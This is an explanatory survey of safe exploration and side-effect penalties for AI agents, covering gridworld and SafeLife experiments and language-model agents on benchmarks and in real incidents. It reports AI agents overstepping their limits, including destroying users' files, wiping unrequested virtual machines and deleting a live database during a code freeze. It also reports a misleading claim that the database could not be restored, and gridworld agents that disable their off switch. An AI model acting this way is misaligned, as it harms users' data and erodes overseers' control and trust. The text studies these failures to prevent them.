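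*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that gives control to either an agent or a person, depending on which is safer. In the paper's example, the agent has never encountered an ambulance, and the person isn't comfortable driving among large trucks. The method looks for the person's blind spots in the simulator, where the person's predicted action would be much worse than the agent's. It looks for the agent's blind spots in the person's demonstrations, where the two would act differently and the person seems to be using a feature that the agent ignores. The method covers hazards that one of them knows how to handle, but not hazards unknown to both, because it assumes that at least one of them uses each feature that matters for safety.

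A slow answer can be as bad as a wrong one. A car at 10 metres per second with good brakes needs 10 metres to stop, and it covers another 20 if it waits two seconds for a reply. To ask before braking, it would have to detect the unfamiliar ground 30 metres ahead. Otherwise it has to brake first and ask afterwards, which requires a safe place to wait, as default caution does. In the theory and experiments above, the helper answers within a single step.

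The person may also get used to saying yes. If only 5 per cent of the robot's questions are about lava, someone who approves every crossing is right 95 per cent of the time and may take a while to notice the habit. With e at 1, asking scores −9.5, half a point worse than crossing without asking. Lowering the threshold for asking can make this worse, because more of the questions will be about harmless gravel. The simulated experts in these experiments don't get tired or careless, so the results can't show how quickly a real person would stop checking. Permission prompts in coding agents raise the same concern.

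## Penalties for side effects

Asking a person works only if that person recognises the hazard and answers in time. A *side-effect penalty* is a general deduction from the task reward for changing the world or losing options, and it requires neither a person on call nor a list of hazards. If a robot can predict that a broken vase stays broken, the penalty favours a path around the vase, even if the robot has not learned that anyone values it.

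The usual alternative is to patch the reward function whenever the agent does something undesirable, but this covers only hazards the designer has foreseen or already seen. Patching may also never be complete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a reward function can be safe only if it encodes a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward function.

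Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they prefer a penalty to a strict ban on irreversible actions. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict ban would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. With a penalty, the small saving from walking through the vase isn't worth the charge, while the large reward for the omelette is. At each step the agent receives

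reward − β · d(s, s′)

where s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the *baseline*, the state against which the penalty measures change, d is the size of the change, and β is the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose all three of d, s′ and β.

### Measuring lost options

A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But after any irreversible action, the baseline is out of reach and d is at its maximum. Breaking a hundred vases is then penalized no more than breaking one, so a robot that has to break something has no reason to be careful with the rest.

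*Relative reachability* instead counts how much harder all the other states have become to reach. Let R(x, y) be the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best policy, and γ is at most 1. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Then

d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max( R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0 )

With γ at 0.99, a state that was 5 steps away and is now 10 steps away adds 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 to the sum. With γ at 1, a delay adds nothing, and only states that can no longer be reached increase the sum.

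Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could earn if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It then receives

reward − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

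where "nothing" is the action of standing still and λ is the weight. Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, which it could pursue for returns of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 if it stood still. Breaking a vase would reduce the second to 0 and leave the others alone. The penalty is then λ · 0.8/2.0, or 0.4λ. None of the auxiliary goals has to be "keep the vase intact". Turner and colleagues' reasoning is that most goals depend on the same few things, such as working equipment and a clear floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually preserve the one its designers care about.

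The third measure pays the agent for the options it leaves open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want another job done in the same place later. When the agent finishes its task, it receives a bonus of

β · Σ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i. Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there, and Nᵢ′ is the number it would need from the baseline. (While the current task is underway, the agent gets the same bonus at every step, multiplied by 1 − γ.) If the agent has broken the vase, Nᵢ is infinite for every task that needs the vase, so those terms are zero. Because the formula uses the larger of Nᵢ and Nᵢ′, the agent earns nothing extra for making a future task easier than it would have been by default.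 In a deterministic environment, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Choosing the baseline

A baseline can be the agent's starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each has led agents to behave strangely.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper illustrates two of these faults with conveyor belts. In one game, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi. If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent is penalised for this loss, so it takes the sushi off the belt. This is *interference*, which means blocking a change that someone else is making.

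In the other game, a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. An agent with this baseline rescues the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

A baseline that skips only the latest action avoids both problems, because the agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it. But dropping a vase from a tall building then brings no penalty, since the vase is still intact one step later, and when it lands, the fall is already part of the baseline. The usual fix is to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, both with and without its latest action, and to compare the two futures.

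| Baseline | What the agent pays for | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Any difference from how things were | Blocks changes made by others |
| Never having acted | Any difference from a world without the agent | Undoes its own useful work |
| Skipping the latest action | The effects of that action | Doesn't repair damage it has already set in motion |

The 2020 paper illustrates the last fault with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing more, so the penalty gives it no reason to go back. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted would close the door, but the same incentive makes the agent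 in the belt example put the rescued vase back on the belt.

A penalty that counts only permanent losses of options, compared with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, should get both cases right. Rescuing a vase makes nothing permanently unreachable, so the agent has no reason to offset the rescue. In the 2018 experiments, however, an agent with this penalty disabled its off switch, because staying on removes no options. Agents penalized for gaining options as well as losing them left the switch alone.

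Comparing the world with one in which the agent did not act also requires a sensible definition of "doing nothing". On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. If the crash is the baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway.

### Experiments on small maps

Turner and colleagues tested combinations of these choices in 2019 on five small maps. An agent had up to 20 steps to finish a task, usually reaching a goal worth 1 point. A side effect subtracted 2 points from a score hidden from the agent. The possible side effects were pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The tests used 30 random auxiliary goals.

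| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, never having acted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, skipping the latest action | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

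The agent in the last row also failed the off-switch test if its penalty counted only losses, or if it couldn't plan ahead. Five random auxiliary goals were enough on the crate map.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 results agree on the main points. With penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, but not with the other baselines. A penalty for being unable to return to the baseline did not stop the agent from pushing a box into the corner, whichever baseline was used. In 2020, they compared a reward for reversibility with the future-task bonus in games where the agent could collect coins faster by jamming boxes against walls. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost the reversibility reward whether or not it jammed boxes. In a two-box game, it jammed both, just as it did with no extra reward.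 With the future-task bonus, the agent went around the boxes and jammed neither. The exact calculation of the bonus ran out of memory with three boxes, and an agent that estimated it with a neural network jammed about one of the three per episode.

These maps show clearly which incentives each design creates, but they are very easy tests of protection against a hazard absent from training. Most of the agents in the table, including the one that passed every test, planned with perfect models of their maps. The others learned from thousands of episodes on the same map where the researchers later tested them, so they had many chances to wedge the crate and break the vase during training.

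### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to a much larger world, the video game SafeLife. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come to life or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which don't affect its reward. Cells next to the agent neither come to life nor die, so it can wreck a moving pattern just by walking past. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent.

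With billions of possible states, the agent couldn't learn a separate value for every state and goal. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number. That number became its only auxiliary reward, an arbitrary goal that the agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue. It spent the remaining 3.9 million steps learning the real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue the arbitrary goal. A standard agent trained on the task reward alone.

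| Task | Side effects, as a share of the standard agent's | Reward compared with the standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells spread at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, even a single meaningless goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes nearly every goal harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But they can't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, when more goals had helped on the small maps. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In another set of runs on the easiest building task, an agent with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as the standard agent, rather than 28 per cent as many.

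They also tested a cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. It prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation on two of the three static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. Where yellow cells spread by themselves, the agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward.

The SafeLife experiment supports the claim that a penalty can protect things the designer never listed, because nobody told the agent that green patterns mattered. But green patterns surrounded the agent throughout training, so it could learn from experience what happens when it disturbs them. Turner and colleagues point out that their agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning. If a hazard was absent from training, the agent may get only one chance to respond to it correctly.

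### A penalty on the lava map

The running example needs two additions before a side-effect penalty can apply. First, suppose the robot can cross the lava to the goal, but its motor burns out on arrival and it never moves again. Second, suppose the run continues after the robot reaches the goal, because it has other deliveries to make. The map has 20 tiles, so there are 20 states with a working robot and one with a burnt-out robot at the goal.

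From the start, the robot can reach all 21 states. It can still reach all of them after taking the dirt route, so that route's penalty is zero when γ is 1. After the lava shortcut it can reach only the state it is in, so it has lost 20 of the 21 states and d is 0.95. If the penalty applies once, at the end of the trip, the shortcut scores −4 − 0.95β and the dirt route scores −6. The robot will therefore take the dirt route if β is above 2.1. The designer doesn't need to specify that lava is bad, or that the true penalty for touching it is 100.

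This calculation assumes that the robot can predict the burnt-out motor. The robot makes its predictions with a model it learned in the source task, where it drove only on dirt. If lava looks like dirt to the robot, or if its input for lava has had no effect on the model, the model predicts that the robot will cross the lava and reach the goal in working order.

| Prediction for the shortcut | Predicted d | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 10 |
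|---|---|---|---|
| The motor burns out | 0.95 | −4.95 | −13.5 |
| 2% chance that the motor burns out | 0.019 | −4.02 | −4.19 |
| The same as dirt | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The dirt route scores −6 in every case. With a correct prediction, β = 10 is more than enough to keep the robot off the lava. If the robot's model gives lava a 2 per cent risk, as the small safety critic did, β has to be above 105. If the model makes the same prediction for lava as for dirt, the penalty is zero whatever its weight, and the robot drives onto the lava.

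A side-effect penalty can replace knowledge of what is bad, but it still depends on a model to predict what an action will do, so any gap in that model is also a gap in the penalty. Attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus have the same weakness, because both depend on estimates of what the agent could still do after acting.

Even a correct prediction can fail to help if the model stops too early. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The values of those goals all fell to zero, and the penalty was exactly λ. If the lava run also ended at the goal, the penalty for arriving would be λ by either route. The two penalties would cancel out, and the shortcut would again score 2 points higher.

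### When the agent can predict more than it was taught to avoid

Side-effect penalties can cover a missing hazard when the source data contain its consequence but give the agent no reason to avoid it. Suppose a warehouse robot has often watched boxes slide harmlessly into a loading pit and stay there. Its training never gave it a reason to keep out of the pit, but its model may well predict that a robot in the pit won't get out, and the penalty then gives it a reason. Likewise, an agent that correctly predicts that its shortcut will break a vase, but attaches no value to the vase, has a reason to go around once the penalty is added.

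These penalties are likely to work less well if the consequence itself is new. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 agent kept a table of which states it could reach from which others. The table started with every pair of different states marked as unconnected, and the agent updated it as it moved. A robot using this method would therefore treat an unvisited lava tile as a dead end and receive a large penalty for stepping onto it. It would also receive a large penalty for stepping onto any other unvisited tile, including dirt on a new map, so it would have to try the tiles to tell them apart. A neural network would estimate the missing entries by extrapolating from other states, and could easily treat lava as passable.

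Some methods learn what is irreversible without modelling inaction at all. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, object that comparing the world with what would have happened otherwise requires a known causal model. Their agent acts at random, and a function h learns to give higher values to states that tend to come later. Vases break by accident but don't repair themselves by accident, so h rises whenever one breaks. The agent then receives

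reward − β · max( h(new state) − h(old state), 0 )

The penalties depend on the behaviour recorded in the training data. If the data came from someone who repairs broken pottery, intact pots would tend to appear last in the recordings, and the agent would be penalised for mending pots. Random behaviour avoids this bias but explores complex environments poorly. Rahaman and colleagues also warn that two states can have the same h because no recorded path connects them. A penalty of zero can therefore mean either that an action is reversible or that there are no data about it, and the agent can't tell which.

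*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't observe the whole state of the world. This version averages each auxiliary value over the states the agent believes possible and penalizes changes in those averages. Even with this averaging, a robot that is certain it is standing on dirt would receive no penalty.

An engineer could combine the penalty with worst-case planning. The robot would then avoid lava that it recognised as new, but it would also avoid harmless new gravel.

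### Harms that leave the options open

A robot can predict the consequences of an action perfectly and still receive no penalty for a serious harm. Suppose a delivery robot parks in front of a fire exit for ten minutes and then drives off. It can again reach every state it could reach before it parked. If there was a fire in those ten minutes, somebody may have died. But d is still zero if the robot's description of the world covers only furniture and floor tiles.

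Turner and colleagues prove that attainable utility preservation only lightly penalizes actions that the agent can easily undo. With the discount they used in SafeLife, an action that takes one step to do and one to undo can change the value of any auxiliary goal by at most 3 per cent of its maximum. This lets the agent move crates out of the way and back, but the penalty is just as small for slamming a door on someone's hand and opening it again.

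Injuries count only if they change something that the penalty measures. In the 2019 experiment with the person, contact removed the person from the map, which made many states unreachable. If contact had only bruised the person and left them on the map, the penalty would have been unaffected. Disclosure is even harder to measure. If a program copies a private document and shows it to a stranger, the document is unchanged and the program has lost no options. To count the disclosure, a penalty would have to represent the change in what the stranger knows.

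Side-effect penalties can also miss slow damage. Suppose a robot kills a little grass each time it crosses a lawn, and its map has only two labels, "lawn" and "mud". For 999 trips the label stays the same and the robot receives no penalty. On the thousandth trip, the label changes to "mud" and the robot receives the penalty for the whole lawn.

Even if the robot's description of the world is complete, relative reachability can also penalize each additional piece of damage less than the one before. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either intact or broken, and nobody can mend a broken one. At the start, all 1,024 combinations are reachable. Breaking the first vase rules out half of them, so d is 0.5. Breaking the second rules out half of the remainder and adds only 0.25. Breaking the tenth adds 0.001. The measure therefore penalizes breaking ten vases more than breaking one, as Krakovna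 and colleagues intended, but a robot that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare the last. Rahaman and colleagues' measure doesn't have this problem, since in their experiments the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one.

The same arithmetic treats all objects alike, so the robot rules out half of the remaining combinations whether it breaks a mug or an oxygen supply. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by importance and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but somebody would again have to say which things matter, and the penalty was meant to make that unnecessary.

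### Useful change and the weight of the penalty

People often want an agent to change the world irreversibly, so a penalty on change may prevent useful work as well as harm. The standard answer is that a large enough reward for a task outweighs the penalty, as when an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. But a penalty weight low enough to permit the useful change is sometimes too low to prevent the harmful one.

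Suppose a robot earns 20 points for tearing down a wall, which makes half of all states permanently unreachable. It will leave the wall standing if β is above 40. On the way, it can save 2 points by driving through a puddle of acid, which makes one in a hundred states permanently unreachable. It will avoid the acid only if β is above 200, so any weight that protects against the acid also stops the demolition. With the lava, any β between 2.1 and 40 would prevent the damage and still allow the demolition.

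Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages useful changes, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in 2018. But a version that penalizes only losses no longer protects the off switch. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that such penalties show promise for some kinds of side effect, but that important challenges remain, which they trace to basic design decisions like the choice of baseline.

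Researchers have set the weight in several ways. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 in their 2018 experiments and kept the one with the best hidden score. This method requires a score that already counts the side effects, so it can't prepare an agent for a hazard nobody has thought of. In 2020 they chose the highest β at which the agent could still complete its task, which requires no knowledge of the hazards. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

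If the penalty weight, λ, is too high, the agent stops acting. In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and higher values made it stop moving. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually during training so that the agent could learn the task before side effects were penalized heavily. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on combining penalties for an agent's actions with rewards for its results, tested training without a task reward. Success fell to zero in every run because doing nothing avoids every penalty.

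*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks an agent's goals instead of weighting them. Task reward comes last, after caution about irreversible change and the other safety goals. A strict ranking removes the need to choose the weight λ, but an agent that followed the ranking literally would give up any amount of useful work for the slightest reduction in impact.

### Adjusting the weight after each mistake

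The most developed recent method adjusts the weight while the agent is at work. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a safe baseline action. After each step, the weight changes by

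η · (loss − α)

where the loss is 1 for a harmful step and 0 for a harmless one, α is the share of harmful steps the designer will accept, and η sets how fast the weight moves. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.1, each harmful step raises the weight by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The agent therefore has to take 19 harmless steps to cancel out one harmful step.

They tested this on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with labels for ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the options for their usefulness, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them for things like harm and honesty. The baseline was the option with the fewest violations. In one of the two games, with ten runs of 100 steps each, the results were:

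| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With α at 15 per cent, violations fell by about two fifths and the agent scored about as well as it did without a penalty, since the difference of 1.5 points is well within the variation between runs. A penalty doesn't always make an agent less useful, at least in a game that tends to reward decent behaviour.

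Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm approaches α or less, even if someone deliberately chooses the worst possible situations. The proof assumes that every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero. A weight of B/κ is enough to prevent harm, where B is the most that a harmful action can gain over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. For the lava, B is 2, so the weight is 2.1 when κ is 0.95, as before, and it grows without limit as κ approaches zero. A hazard that every rater mistakes for safe ground has a κ of zero, so the guarantee fails for the same reason that the robot's penalty failed on the lava map.

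The robot also has to survive its mistakes to learn from them. The weight starts at zero and rises by 0.095 per harmful step, so it would pass 2.1 after 23 encounters with lava, but the robot burns out in the first. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

Other recent work penalises harms that somebody has already identified. *RLVP* recommends penalising only specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. This is harder for an agent to exploit than a vague measure of impact, but somebody must again list the harmful actions in advance. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising those harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in situations designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the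 share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the agents who had asked for help succeeded correspondingly less often.

The researchers then gave the agents feedback on the effects of their earlier actions through automatic reports of downstream errors. One version listed all the edited files when something broke, and another identified the code that had caused the failure. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

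## Language-model agents and tools absent from their safety training

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or operate a browser. Unlike the lava robot's training, the agent's training has usually included descriptions of the danger. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous number of documents, many of which warn against deleting files that have no backup. The agent is more like the warehouse robot, which had seen boxes slide into a loading pit but had never had a reason to keep out of it.

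### How a language model learns caution

Developers teach models caution mostly after pretraining. One method is to train the model on harmful requests followed by refusals. Another is to train it on pairs of responses to the same request, making the better one more likely. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the second method to agents with tools, scoring safety and helpfulness separately.

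Developers also use reinforcement learning in simulated tool environments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions if the user edited files while the agents were working. During training, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

Finally, developers put written rules into the model's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a policy on which actions need the user's confirmation. The company can change this policy quickly if a problem turns up.

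The source task is the training conversations and simulated tools, and the target task is the user's computer. If an agent could restore every deleted folder in training, a delete command with no backup is a missing hazard. A "send" command that reached only simulated recipients in training is also a missing hazard when it reaches real people. The model may still be able to explain these hazards well, even though its safety training didn't include them.

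### Not knowing, not noticing and not acting

Suppose a user with a nearly full disk asks an agent to free up space, and the agent deletes the only copy of the family photos. A few questions would help find the cause.

| Cause | Asked whether unchecked deletion is risky | Shown a log of the deletion | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know the danger | Says no | Finds nothing wrong | An explanation |
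| It doesn't notice the danger in this case | Says yes | Finds nothing wrong | A reminder about these files |
| It notices but deletes anyway | Says yes | Calls it risky | A check that can block the command |
| It can't tell that there is no backup | Says yes | May call it risky | Looking for a backup first |

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, ran three tests of this kind. They collected 328 risky runs from a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. For the knowledge test, they summarised each run in general terms and asked a model whether the action was risky. The identification test asked the same question about the full log. For the execution test, they cut the log off just before the risky action and let the model continue. Another language model scored the continuation from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passed.

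All the models had pass rates above 98 per cent for knowledge. Pass rates for identifying the risk in the log ranged from 60 to 88 per cent, with an average of 78.2 per cent, and those for execution ranged from 5 to 26 per cent, with an average of 13.3 per cent. On average, then, the models failed the execution test in 86.7 per cent of cases but missed the risk in only 21.8 per cent. Even if every missed risk led to a failed execution, in at least 64.9 per cent of cases a model could identify the risk but still acted unsafely.

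The true gap is probably smaller. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have passed the first two tests. The identification test also included the risky action in the log, and criticising a deletion is easier than foreseeing it. Finally, the researchers had picked these situations because agents had already behaved badly in them.

The remedies tested by Tang and colleagues are better evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14 to 45 per cent across eight models. The rate rose to 69 per cent when a second copy of the same model checked each proposed action with the help of a summary in general terms. The second copy had no extra knowledge, so the first must often have failed to use what it had. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because most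 safety training took place in conversations, not in work with tools. The newest model they tested was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, so the rates are out of date. But the gap between identifying a hazard and acting on that knowledge was no smaller in the more capable models.

### Safety training tested on new tools

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested whether safety carries over to tools outside the training set. All the defences it compared used the same 55 file-system tasks, either to train the model or to build a store of experience. The researchers then tested the defences, without further adjustment, in eight other settings, including a terminal, a database, a discussion site and an online shop.

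| Defence | Share of attacks that succeeded with the new tools |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0–63.4% |
| MAGE, a competing method | 15.9–33.6% |
| ReDiR, the paper's own method | 0.0–6.8% |

Each range covers the models tested. ReDiR let through at most 13.3 per cent of attacks in any combination of model and setting. This is impressive transfer from only 55 tasks. Pretraining may explain part of it, because the model already had a good deal of information about databases and shops, and the 55 tasks perhaps only had to teach it to apply it.

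However, the experiment held out tools, not kinds of hazard. Deleting a database table is a new command for an agent trained on files, but it does much the same harm as deleting a file.

There seems to be no published study that removes one kind of hazard from an agent's safety training and then tests the agent on that hazard. A researcher could run one with three copies of the same pretrained model. The first would get the full safety training, the second would get the same training without any examples of destroyed data, and the third would get no safety training. All three would then do tasks in which they could destroy data. If the second copy were as careful as the first, caution learned from other hazards would have carried over to the missing one. If it were as careless as the third but could still explain why the deletion was dangerous, pretraining would have taught it about the danger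 without making it cautious. Removing the hazard from pretraining too would be much harder, because warnings about lost files are very common.

An agent's caution also has to survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that 84 per cent of the gain from safety training remained after the model was further trained for helpfulness. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the caution extends to tools absent from safety training.

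### Benchmarks of harm during ordinary work

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) gives agents a real browser, terminal, file system and messaging platform, and tests them on more than 350 tasks in eight risk categories. In tasks that left room for unsafe behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely 49 per cent of the time and o3-mini 73 per cent. Some simulated users have bad intentions, so these rates include both obedience to harmful requests and accidents.

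OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, covers deliberate misuse, malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads, and misbehaviour by the model itself. *OSGuard* (2026) argues that many tasks in such benchmarks make the harmful goal or the attack explicit. Its tasks are ordinary requests that become dangerous only because of the current state of the computer, which is closer to the situation of an agent facing a hazard that was absent from its training.

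*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more than anyone asked. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. The folder contains two junk files, two project files, and ".env.old", which holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files. Three of the four agents in this example destroyed the login details.

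The benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. A run counts as overeager if the agent changes something, or reads something sensitive, without authority. To make sure each scenario measured caution, the researchers ran scripted cautious, moderate and overeager agents through it and kept the scenario only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one.

Each prompt also had two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to do. In paired scenarios, Claude Code was never overeager with this paragraph and was overeager in 17.1 per cent of runs without it. The agents were evidently much better at obeying written limits than at supplying their own.

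The program running the model affected how often agents were overeager more than the choice of model did. Agents in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, were overeager in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let the agent continue without asking, the rate ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1 per cent of runs in one program and 27.7 per cent in another. But the score doesn't measure whether the agent finished its task, so an agent that asked a question and then did nothing would get a perfect score.

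### What developers measure before release

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, on tasks in which somebody had planted changes that the agent might overwrite.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Earlier models had extra prompts telling them to be careful, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. The planted changes were deliberately difficult, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that the model destroys data in 17 per cent of ordinary sessions. OpenAI had also been training against this hazard since at least GPT-5.3-Codex, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that were absent from training.

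In a second evaluation, which covered a wider range of harms, OpenAI restarted real internal coding sessions at various points, with another model simulating the tools, and compared what GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did next. Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, though these remained rare. In one session, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and wiped work on them. It later wrote that some of the work might be lost.

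OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour partly to the model's assumption that an action is allowed unless explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. Scobee and Sastry's robot had the same default but no information about lava, whereas Sol almost certainly had the information that deletion destroys data. In a related test, Sol's written reasoning described planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5's did, so at least sometimes it had identified the deletion before acting.

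Other accidents look more like a failure to detect the hazard. A week after the release, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Sottiaux explained that the model had tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access to the computer and turned off its protections. No penalty on side effects would have prevented these deletions, because the model predicted that it would delete something worthless.

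Newer models can be less destructive than older ones. According to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card in *Claude Code*, researchers restarted sessions at points that had led to destructive actions. Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively again in roughly 40 to 48 per cent of cases and its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, in 15 to 25 per cent.

### The database at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in an X post, reproduced by NDTV, that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he said was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records.

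The deletion took place during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent afterwards wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and had "panicked instead of thinking". This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its action. The agent's statements were also unreliable. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he reported in posts quoted by LatestLY that the restoration had worked.

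"Missing hazard" describes most of this accident poorly. Warnings against touching a live database are common in writing about software, and the agent ignored an instruction not to change anything. But the description may fit one part, because the agent could apparently reach the live data while doing development work. If test data and live data looked the same to it, this was also a case of aliasing.

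According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by starting to separate development and production databases automatically, improving its restore function and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. If the agent can't reach the live database, it can't delete it, whether or not it would have recognised the database as live.

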